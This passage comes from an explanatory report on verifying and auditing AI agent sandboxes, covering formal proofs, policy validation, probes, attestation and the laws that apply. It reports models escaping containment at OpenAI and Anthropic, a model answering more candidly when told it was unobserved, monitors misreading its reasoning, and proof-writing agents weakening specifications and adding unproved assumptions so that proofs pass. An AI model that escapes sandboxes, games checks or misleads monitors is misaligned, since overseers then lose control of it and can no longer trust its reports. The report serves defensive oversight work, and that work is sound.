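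Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. But an agent that can almost never update a record is of little use to a hospital. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing anything. The recorded agents may never have had a chance to do either, so the test could have been unfair to them even if the rules match the policy. The study did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the rules, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

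Cedar's tools would catch a rule about a tool that doesn't exist, but not a rule that requires confirmation for reading a record when the policy requires it for changing one. Only the language model compares the rules with the English text, and nothing proves that its comparison is correct.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an unsolved problem. Ideally, the English instructions and the formal policy would agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check that directly, because the English may have several meanings. Even after someone has settled what a word such as "sensitive" covers, an automated comparison can only be probably right. Existing tools for translating English into rules also don't guarantee any limit on how far the rules might depart from the English.

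Testing the finished rules helps, but an AI system that writes policies may fit them too closely to the tests. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives this as the reason for a new tool that uses Z3 to prove properties of rules in CEL, the language of Agent Sandbox's admission policy. Someone still has to choose the property, but the tool can then establish that a rule has it for all inputs, including ones that no test covers.

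A solver could at least show people where the English is unclear. A team could have two language models independently translate the same instructions into policies, then use the solver to find a request that one policy allows and the other denies. For the example agent, one translation of "see no host credentials" might block the SSH agent, which signs requests without revealing its keys, while the other allows it. The team could then decide which reading it intended. If both models misread the instruction in the same way, the solver would find no disagreement, so someone should also read a summary of what the final policy allows.

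## Proof applied to the software that enforces the rules

A solver can prove that a rule file permits only what its author intended, but the proof is of little use if the software that enforces the rules applies them incorrectly. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that Claude Code had such a fault in March 2026. When an agent joined several shell commands with `&&`, Claude Code checked only the first against the list of denied commands. A denied command would therefore have run if it came second, even if a solver had confirmed that the list was correct.

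Some researchers try to prove that the software enforcing the rules is correct. Others write the rules into programs, in languages strict enough for a machine to check, so the rules may not need a separate file.

### A proof about an agent framework

An agent framework is the program that turns a model's output into actions and carries them out, so it can refuse an action before the operating system receives it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified part of PocketFlow, a minimal open-source framework.

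Their proof assumes nothing about how the AI behaves. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represented the AI as a function with an output type but no body. In simplified form:

```
method NextAction() returns (a: Action)
```

The function that represents the model, which verification researchers call a havoc oracle, has no code to examine, so Dafny accepts a proof only if it works for every value of type `Action`. The proof therefore also holds for a model that an attacker has tricked, or one far more capable than today's.

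Moon and Varshney then built two models of the framework. The abstract model is the specification and contains only permitted events. In it, the agent may read files under the workspace folder, call tools on an allowlist, and take a limited number of steps. The detailed model follows the framework's dispatch loop, the code that receives each action and decides how to handle it. A refused action appears in this model as an event with no outside effect.

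The proof must match every step of the detailed model with a step of the abstract one. Let `m` and `i` be states of the abstract and detailed models, `a` an action, and `f` and `e` events in the two models. The relation `R` pairs states that correspond, and `Q` pairs events. `P_abs` and `P_det` are the safety policies for the two models.

```
Start:   R(m0, i0)

Step:    if R(m, i), and action a can take i to i' with event e,
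         then a can take m to some m' with some event f,
         where R(m', i') and Q(f, e)

Safety:  for each such pair of steps,
         P_abs(m, a, f, m')  implies  P_det(i, a, e, i')
```

If these three conditions hold, the detailed model refines the abstract one. The theorem is that if the abstract model obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and the detailed model refines it, then the detailed model also obeys its policy for every sequence:

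```
for all actions a0, a1, a2, ... and every step n:
    P_det(i_n, a_n, e_n, i_n+1)
```

The two models start in corresponding states. Whatever the AI does next, the abstract model has a matching step, which is safe, so the detailed model's step is safe too. The new states also correspond, so the same reasoning applies to each later action.

### Effects outside the interface

The theorem is about events in a model. It applies to real files and networks only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the framework's list of typed actions, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The assumption fails if the agent can reach the network by calling Python directly or through a flaw in the kernel, so they recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox.

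The guarantee would be weak for an agent with a shell tool. If `run_command` is on the allowlist, the agent is permitted to call it, and the theorem doesn't limit what the command does. The example agent has to run uv and other programs, so the sandbox around it would still provide most of the protection. The proof is better suited to an agent with a few narrow tools, such as one that looks up customers' orders.

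The policy itself can also be wrong. For file reads, the theorem guarantees that every recorded path passes a `StartsWith` test against the workspace folder. If this test only compares text, as its name suggests, `/workspace/../etc/passwd` passes, which is the same mistake as in the example agent's `save_file` function. The framework could resolve each path first, but the stated guarantee does not require it to.

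### Checking that a specification has content

Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specification, both models of the framework and the proof. A language model with this job could succeed too easily by writing a specification that merely describes what the code already does. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property has access to the framework's interface and a template, but not to its code. The result must then pass three gates:

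- The specification has to parse and pass Dafny's type checks within 30 seconds.
- The proof has to fail when the pipeline removes its main content. If it still succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- The proof has to fail when a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

They tried this on two small agents, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. Each of the four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's workflow.

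The gates missed one empty specification. The second agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the language model could see the code, it left the list of tool calls empty and proved that every call on the list was permitted, which was true only because the list was empty. Nothing in the specification limited which documents the agent could read. When the code was hidden, the model treated each document as a tool call, so the property covered the documents. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each protected list can contain at least one item.

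### Formal rules above unproved software

Other systems described as using formal methods do not prove that their enforcement software is correct. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each file, process and connection a set of permissions. One permission, Visible, lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. The Z3 solver checks a configuration against general policies, such as the rule that a downloaded script never has more permissions than the agent that runs it.

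A compiler then turns the rules into checks on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Linux has several calls for similar jobs, such as `open` and `openat`, which both open files. A single call can also need two permissions, as `sendfile` does because it both reads and writes. If the compiler's table omits a call, the agent can get around a rule that passed the Z3 check. Lu and colleagues do not prove that the table is complete.

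The ClawLess paper also assumes that the enforcing software, including gVisor, has no vulnerabilities, while conceding that no such software exists. By its count, gVisor had one published vulnerability in ten years and Docker had 37, although the difference may partly reflect how closely people examined each. The paper reports no tests of ClawLess.

In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) proposes proofs for agents' skills, which can include scripts. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs. A program analyzer works out everything its scripts could do, and a typed interface blocks undeclared actions by the model. A solver then looks for a sequence of up to 100 actions that changes something without a matching entry in the audit log. According to Metere's theorem, a skill that passes all three checks stays within its declared capabilities if the analyzer misses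 nothing and the software running the skill is correct.

The released code uses weaker methods by default. Its analyzer searches for text patterns, so it could miss a call written in an unusual way. The code also tries every sequence of actions instead of using a solver. Metere's worked example has three capabilities, which gives four possibilities at each step and about 10^60 sequences of 100 actions. That is far too many to try, though Metere considers eight steps manageable. A mistaken proof would be serious because the system no longer requires human approval for irreversible actions once a skill has the "formal" label.

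Metere's system repeats the checks whenever it loads a skill, so users don't have to trust the skill's author, but they do have to trust the checker. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), an architecture paper, likewise counts independent checkers in general as part of the trusted architecture.

### Verified kernels

All these systems run on an operating system kernel. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges. It had existed for nearly a decade when researchers disclosed it in April 2026. A proof about the kernel would support every rule that depends on the kernel.

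The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel whose main job is to keep programs apart. Machine-checked proofs connect its high-level specifications to its binary code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may remain in boot code, handwritten assembly and cache handling, which people review by hand. The proofs also don't cover timing channels, through which a program can infer secrets from how long operations take. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that some seL4 configurations are unverified, and that even a verified kernel cannot isolate programs if somebody sets up the system badly.

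A company could put an agent's whole Linux system inside one seL4 compartment. seL4's proof would then support the barrier around Linux, but Linux itself would still have to enforce a rule such as "write only in the workspace".

Verified systems such as seL4 took expert teams years to build, according to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026). AI has sharply reduced that effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of rented servers. These costs exclude the time of the two researchers, who designed the overall approach and wrote 6,058 prompts.

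The proof includes a sandbox. A user can run any unverified program in it, and the program cannot corrupt the kernel or change any file, except through files that were already open when it started. The proof doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another, so it supports a rule about writing files but not one about keeping secrets. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including one that could have let a new program execute leftover instructions from an earlier process.

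Agent sandboxes change often, so the effort of updating a proof may matter as much as the effort of writing the first one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The typical update took an agent 35 minutes, and the slowest took about 12 hours.

A smaller project had similar time savings. According to a talk published by Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days with Claude's help. The estimate for doing the work without AI was five to six months.

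Earlier in 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to prove a theorem from the seL4 project after about a minute of reasoning. The xv6 agents used newer models and could also spend weeks correcting their proofs with feedback from a proof checker. Linux, the kernel under most agent sandboxes, is thousands of times larger than xv6, so these results do not mean that anyone could soon verify it. A proxy or a policy parser is a more realistic target.

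### The cost of trusting a proof

*AI with Authority* argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. The xv6 project provides some support for this. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past a bug it had not recognized. Others weakened a function's specification to make the proof easier.

In the most serious case, agents had proved that the file system survives a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk each time, so it did not cover data stored before the failure. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read in full. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished. They then proved a theorem that covers files across power failures.

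An auditor does not need to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, because a program called Rocq checks them, but does need to understand the theorem's statement. The definitions behind the main theorem take up 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for a standard model of the processor. About two-thirds of the 4,627 lines describe the machine and its devices, so other projects could reuse them. Even so, this is a lot to review for a kernel of 6,657 lines.

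The machine model can be wrong too. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared theirs with three reference implementations, they found 35 discrepancies. In one, their disk model handled requests strictly in order, but the reference implementation did not.

### Rules inside a program that a machine can check

Zhou and colleagues take the opposite approach to a separate policy file. Their agent writes a program in Haskell for each task, and a type checker has to accept the program before it runs. In Haskell, a program's type states what kinds of outside effect it can have. A rule about files might look like this:

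```haskell
task :: Path -> RIO ()
task workspace = do
  notes   <- readRIO (workspace // "notes.txt")
  secrets <- readRIO "/etc/passwd"               -- type error
  writeRIO (workspace // "copy.txt") notes
```

`RIO` restricts the program to files in authorized folders. A `Path` grants access to a folder, and the agent cannot make one from ordinary text, so the type checker rejects the fourth line. The expression `workspace // "../etc/passwd"` has the right type, but the `//` operator resolves the path when the program runs and rejects anything outside the folder.

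This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the type checker also rejects some harmless programs. This approach requires the agent to work in Haskell. A tool that runs outside the language, such as uv, would still need a sandbox or a trusted wrapper.

To test the approach against severe attacks, Zhou and colleagues forced parts of the agent to obey any malicious instructions they read. Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without the policies, depending on the model, but none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.8 completed from 557 to 312 out of 735.

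Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, go further by verifying the interpreter that runs the agent's code. Their language, LLMbda, attaches a label such as "secret" or "untrusted" to every value. They show why this is hard to get right with a leak in CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks labels. A program with the same structure could be:

```
a = True
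b = True
if secret: a = False
if a:      b = False
if b:      send("hello")
```

If `secret` is true, `a` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the next assignment, so `b` stays true with no label, and the program sends the message. If `secret` is false, `b` becomes false and the program sends nothing. Anyone watching for the message learns the secret, although the policy forbids sending secret data. The policy is correct, but the interpreter tracks labels incorrectly.

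Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that if LLMbda's interpreter runs the same program with two different secrets, the probabilities of its public results are the same, except that the program may fail to finish more often with one secret than with the other. Like the monitors that Schneider studied, LLMbda has to enforce a stricter rule than this, so it blocks some harmless programs.

Programmers can relax the rule with a command called `endorse`, which marks untrusted data as trusted. An auditor can search for every use of the command, and the researchers proved that `endorse` cannot expose secret data. On a banking benchmark with 16 user tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file to pay a bill, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers disabled `endorse`, the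 agent resisted this attack but completed fewer legitimate tasks.

### What remains trusted

Each proof has a different trusted base. The table omits the hardware and the proof checkers or solvers, which all these systems rely on.

| System | What the proof or check covers | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow, by Moon and Varshney | A model of the dispatch loop | The policy, the code that reads the AI's output, Dafny's compiler, Python and the operating system |
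| ClawLess, by Lu and colleagues | The rules | The translation into system calls, gVisor and the programs that check each call |
| seL4 | The kernel, in verified configurations | Boot code, some assembly and the system's setup |
| xv6, by Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The kernel and a few user programs | The models of the processor, memory and devices, and the tools that load them into Rocq |
| Typed Haskell, by Zhou and colleagues | Every program the agent writes | Haskell's compiler and the library that defines the policy |
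| LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues | The interpreter | The labels on incoming data, the use of `endorse` and the code that contacts the AI |

Nobody has combined these pieces into a proof that covers everything from an agent's policy file down to the hardware. Combining them would also require proof that their assumptions fit together. For example, someone would have to prove that the operating system prevents an agent from bypassing PocketFlow's list of actions.

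The table also weakens the case for putting rules in a separate file. The Haskell version keeps its rules inside the program, as the example agent's Python functions do, but a machine can check every program the agent writes. For automated checking, whether a tool can analyze a rule matters more than whether the rule is declarative or embedded. A type is itself a kind of declarative rule, even though it is part of a program.

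The choice may still matter to human readers. A compliance officer could probably learn to read a list of hosts more quickly than a Haskell library, though neither Zhou and colleagues nor Garby and colleagues tested this. A company can also change a separate file without releasing new software.

A verified enforcer can keep that advantage. Moon and Varshney's theorem holds for any workspace folder, tool allowlist and step limit, so a team could store these three settings in a short file and change them without redoing the proof about the framework. A solver could check each change against the company's limits.

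## Tests of the running system and access for outside auditors

A proof about enforcement software assumes that the software is running and has loaded the right policy. To confirm that, someone has to examine the machine. They can validate the policy file, compare it with the rules in force, attempt forbidden actions from inside the sandbox, or obtain signed evidence of what the machine loaded. A sandbox can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

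### Validating the file

GitHub's Copilot programming tools can read a company's rules from a file called `managed-settings.json`. In September 2026, GitHub released a validator for this file. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an October article from the software consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed JSON and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". An administrator could therefore write a rule that never takes effect and see no error message.

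In simplified form, a company that wants every agent to run in a sandbox or not at all might write:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailible": true,
  }
}
```

JSON does not allow the comma after the last setting, so a strict parser rejects the whole file. Deleting the comma lets the file parse, but `failIfUnavailable` is still misspelled as `failIfUnavailible`. Software that ignores unknown names could then run the agent unconfined on any machine where the sandbox failed to start. A validator finds the comma by parsing the file, and the misspelling by comparing each name with a schema, which lists the supported settings and their possible values.

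Passing the check shows that the software can read every line of the file, but not that the settings are right, since `"enabled": false` is also valid. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), every setting is optional, so a file that never mentions the sandbox can also pass.

Another source of settings can override a valid file. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings reference* gives first priority to a company's device management software, then to GitHub's server, a file on the machine and the user's own preferences. The file also governs only the tools that support it. GitHub (2026) calls any client outside a company's policy a gap. GitHub also notes that coverage varies between the two environments that run Copilot's cloud sessions. According to Convective, the local sandbox in the Copilot app does not apply to cloud sessions or remote machines.

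VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, a guide for a widely used code editor, therefore tells administrators to verify the controls in the tools their developers use. Convective suggests starting a new session after every change and checking which rules the agent loaded.

### Comparing the file with the rules in force

To detect drift, a program can read the declared file, ask the running system for its current settings and list the differences. For the example agent, it could compare the file in version control with the output of `openshell policy get --full`. If someone had attached the GitHub provider, the list of hosts might look like this:

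```
  mirror.example.org
  api.model.example
+ github.com          from the GitHub provider
+ api.github.com      from the GitHub provider
```

A reviewer who read only the file would miss both added hosts. If the team wanted them, it has to record that it accepts the difference. Otherwise the same warning will appear every day and people will stop reading it. That record also needs reviewing, because an entry in it can hide a real fault.

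If the program finds no differences, the file matched the rules the system reported at that moment, but the two may differ later. Copilot tools fetch managed settings when a user signs in and refresh them hourly, so a machine can follow an old rule for up to an hour after an administrator changes it. Scheduled comparisons can also miss short sessions. If each sandbox lasts 20 minutes and the comparison runs once an hour, about two-thirds of the sandboxes will start and finish between comparisons. A team can avoid this by comparing at launch and again whenever the policy changes.

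A system can also report rules that it doesn't enforce. A Kubernetes cluster without the plugin that enforces network rules will still list those rules exactly as they appear in the configuration file.

### Attempting forbidden actions

A probe is a program that attempts actions from inside the sandbox and records what happens. For the example agent, a team could write down the results it expects before running the probe:

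| Action | Expected result | Result under the example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the workspace | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write a file in `/tmp` | Refused | Allowed |
| Read a fake credential in the user's home folder | Refused | Refused |
| uv downloads from the package mirror | Allowed | Allowed |
| uv posts a file to the package mirror | Refused | Allowed |
| The agent contacts a test server that the team owns | Refused | Refused |

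The probe would reveal two faults that a reader of the YAML could easily miss. OpenShell's baseline makes `/tmp` writable, and the missing `enforcement` line lets the upload succeed. The team can notice that these results are wrong without knowing either cause.

It is also useful to test actions that should succeed. If a sandbox's network connection had failed, every request would fail and the sandbox would appear perfectly sealed. The team should also check the test server's log, since a program can report an error after its data has reached the server.

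With OpenShell, a test's result depends on which program tries to connect. The policy lets uv reach the mirror, so a separate test program might fail to connect even though uv can upload files. The tests therefore have to use the same programs that the agent uses for its real work.

ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* describes a tool that runs inside a sandbox, explores what it can reach and writes a report. It doesn't need a list of expected results. ControlPlane, a security company, runs it regularly on various agent tools to track how their sandboxes change. A team could save a report from its own sandbox and compare it with a new one after each update.

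The report can be incomplete, since a faster mode skips some large folders and can miss sockets in them, which are connection points between programs on the same machine. A more serious problem arises when the sandbox belongs to a command-line agent, because the user has to ask the agent to run the probe, and the agent could intercept the report and rewrite it. ControlPlane acknowledges that the tool does not protect against this. A team could reduce the risk by launching the probe from a separate process and checking the results against the proxy's log, which the agent can't edit.

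A refused attempt shows only that this attempt failed. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the July escape. On July 6, after OpenAI had rebuilt a package service that its agents had compromised, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through that service failed. Someone running those three requests as a test would have recorded a pass, but an agent reached the internet about 35 hours later.

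### Attesting what the machine loaded

Attestation can show which software and policy a machine started with, even to someone who doesn't trust the machine's operator. It usually relies on a security chip that keeps a running fingerprint. Before each piece of software starts, the piece before it calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes, and the chip combines that hash with the earlier value:

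```
value = 0
value = hash(value, hash(startup software))
value = hash(value, hash(kernel))
value = hash(value, hash(sandbox software))
value = hash(value, hash(effective policy))
```

Software can add to the value but can't set it to a number of its choice. To check the machine, an auditor sends it a random number. The chip signs the value together with that number, so the operator can't reuse an old answer. The auditor then compares the value with the one the approved software and policy should produce.

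If the values match and the chip is genuine, the machine loaded exactly those files. The files may still contain mistakes. If the auditor expected a policy without an `enforcement` line, attestation would confirm that the example agent's sandbox had loaded it.

The fingerprint has to cover the policy as well as the sandbox software. Otherwise, the operator can load any policy without changing the fingerprint. OpenShell can reload network rules during a session, so the sandbox would need to add each new version of the rules to the fingerprint before applying it. The auditor would also need every version, in order, to calculate the expected fingerprint.

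The four checks would find different faults in the example agent's sandbox:

| Fault | Validation | Comparison | Probe | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A syntax error keeps the new policy from loading | Yes | Yes | If it tries something that only the new policy forbids | If it covers the policy |
| The `enforcement` line is missing | No | No | If it tries an upload | No |
| A provider adds hosts | No | Yes | If it tries those hosts | If it covers the effective policy |
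| The cluster cannot enforce network rules | No | No | Yes | If it covers the cluster's network software |
| The author allows a host that the agent does not need | No | No | No | No |

No check finds the last fault because the file, the system and the author all agree.

### Checks before every evaluation

After its incidents, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside that environment. Anthropic wants testers to check this configuration before every evaluation, not only when they build the environment.

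Checking a shared template once would not be enough if individual tests can change its settings. At OpenAI, the strictness of the network rules varied between workloads before the July escape. A tester could have each environment try to contact an outside server that the tester owns, and refuse to start the model if the connection succeeds. This check would probably have stopped the affected runs at Irregular, where the connection was open.

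Anthropic also asks for a longer examination before a series of runs. The model to be tested first analyzes the configuration without running anything. It then tries to escape the sandbox, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers should give the model no internet access and ideally run the examination inside a second sandbox.

Starting with the static analysis makes sense because it carries little risk, and people can repair the faults it finds before the model attempts anything. The live test can then reveal faults that don't appear in the configuration because they are in the software that enforces it.

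The number of trials in a live test matters because an evaluation may have thousands of runs. If a model escapes in an average of one in 1,000 attempts, ten trials would have about a 1% chance of revealing the weakness, but an evaluation with 1,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of at least one escape. Testers would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding the weakness before the evaluation.

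Some of the practices are meant for cases where the configuration is still wrong. Prompts should give the model an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about its environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection is open, the instruction still applies but the claim is false, and Claude's false belief that it had no access may have contributed to the incidents. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, since models often look for other routes when a task is impossible. Monitoring should end the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

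### The contained model as inspector

A model's abilities are a good reason to ask it to inspect its own sandbox. A weaker inspector could miss a fault that the tested model would find during the evaluation. A model can also read more settings and make more attempts to find faults than a small team of people.

If the model reports a fault, people can verify it by repeating the attempt. A report that the model found nothing is much harder to interpret, because the sandbox may be sound, the model may not have tried hard enough, or it may have found a fault and not reported it.

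Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents found that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. However, when investigators later questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because they judged from its written reasoning that it was attacking a simulation. An inspector that relies on the contained model's explanations can make the same mistake.

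An honest model can also miss things. Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on AI agents and missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

Testers can partly measure how far to trust a model's inspection of a sandbox by planting known faults in it. If the model reports 18 of 20 planted faults, its finding that the sandbox has no others is more credible than if it reports five. This test measures ability better than honesty, since a deceptive model could report the obvious planted faults and leave out a real one it could use. A second inspection by another developer's model would help, although similar training could cause both models to miss the same faults.

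The instruction to stop after a successful escape is only a prompt. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The second sandbox and the human supervisor provide protection if the model does not follow the instruction.

Testers should also consider whether the records of these tests could end up in training data. According to OpenAI, the agents that found a new way to exchange messages in July had been trained while they had access to an earlier, unintended message board. OpenAI does not say that the training caused the later behavior. Still, training a model on records of successful escape attempts could teach it to make more of them.

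### Continual tests at OpenAI

In its August plan of action, OpenAI said it was adding automated probers, which regularly test whether controls work as intended, and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. The plan covers the sandboxes, infrastructure configuration and supporting services. OpenAI also aims to make testing by AI agents more autonomous and continuous.

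OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a large test in which the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. According to 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, the models had the source code, configuration and documentation of the systems they were attacking. They found weaknesses in the virtual machines, and flaws or misconfigurations in almost every service the sandbox was allowed to contact, such as those for logging and authentication. Each of these could have given an agent limited internet access.

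An auditor who read a list of permitted services would probably have approved the ones for logging and authentication, because the training system needs them. The tests show how much an auditor can miss this way when a capable model is looking for faults. 程 reports that the models used hundreds of billions of tokens in the tests, worth tens of millions of yuan (several million US dollars), an amount most companies could not spend on checking a sandbox.

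OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company's strongest models were continually testing its containment. Repeating the tests helps because the services, settings and models all change. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often these tests find a fault, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate is falling.

A developer also has to test controls that operate only in an emergency. On September 20, an OpenAI research model reached the internet through a gap in the training environment's network filtering. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the shutdown failed.

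OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An auditor could check the 35-second limit by starting a harmless job, triggering the alarm and timing the response. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. A test is needed to confirm that automatic shutdown works, even if a configuration file shows that it is switched on.

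### What outsiders can check without permission

Anyone can install an open-source runtime such as OpenShell, read its code and probe it under its published default policy. They do not need NVIDIA's permission, and they can publish what they find. ControlPlane can likewise test agent tools that companies distribute to the public, even when the code is secret.

These tests apply to the product as distributed. A company that uses OpenShell may have changed the policy, attached providers or chosen a cluster that doesn't enforce network rules. Outsiders can't tell from the public code which of these it has done. With attestation, an auditor could build the public version, calculate its expected fingerprint and check that a company's machine had loaded that version.

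The same method could help a developer that hires an outside tester. Anthropic could ask a company like Irregular for signed evidence that each test machine had loaded a policy that allows no internet access. The two companies would first have to agree on the policy, and that step alone would have exposed their misunderstanding.

Publishing a full configuration lets attackers study it too. This risk is worth taking seriously, because in OpenAI's October tests, models that had the configuration found many ways to exploit the system. A developer could instead show the configuration to auditors who agree to keep it secret.

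### Access that a developer grants

METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents is one example of access for an outside auditor. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and the two organizations can extend it if both agree. Anthropic calls the access "wide-ranging" but does not mention permission to inspect current configurations or run probes.

OpenAI has made similar arrangements. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, assessed how OpenAI's models behaved in the July incident, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings. These reviews began after the incident. OpenAI chose the reviewers, agreed to the terms, and could have refused outside review.

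Outside evaluators may also need checking. After its July incident, the UK's AI Security Institute added real-time monitoring of its evaluations and reassessed how it designs them. The institute had support from the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government body.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The effective policy, recent probe results and the timing of the last shutdown drill would all be suitable evidence. OpenAI says it is working toward full safety cases. The documentation could give outside auditors more evidence, but only if they could see it and repeat some of the tests.

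### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, so it should include something about containment. However, the law sets no rules for a sandbox's network access or file permissions, and developers can withhold details to protect security or trade secrets.

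New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. These reports could alert officials to a containment failure after it happens. But California defines a critical incident narrowly, and an open connection that led to no injury might not qualify.

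The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering containment settings. It lists sandboxes, including virtual machines and isolated code execution, among the measures for preventing a model from copying itself out of a company's systems. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use other measures that achieve the same purpose. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. An auditor could use the code to ask whether a developer has a sandbox, but not to determine which hosts the sandbox should block.

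Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will reveal more about containment if developers have made specific promises that auditors can check. An auditor can test a sample of training jobs if the developer has promised that none can reach the internet, but almost any sandbox could pass if the developer has promised only "appropriate isolation".

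These laws apply mainly to the companies that build the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, uses legal thresholds based on computing power. A hospital that gives an agent access to patient records could have a much more dangerous policy than a developer's test environment and still fall outside all of these laws. Other laws, such as those on medical privacy, may apply to the hospital, but they were not written for agent sandboxes.

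Some American policymakers want closer supervision of AI developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as the US government does with large banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. An examiner on site could ask for a probe or a shutdown drill at short notice while the system was doing its usual work, without waiting for an incident or the developer's invitation.
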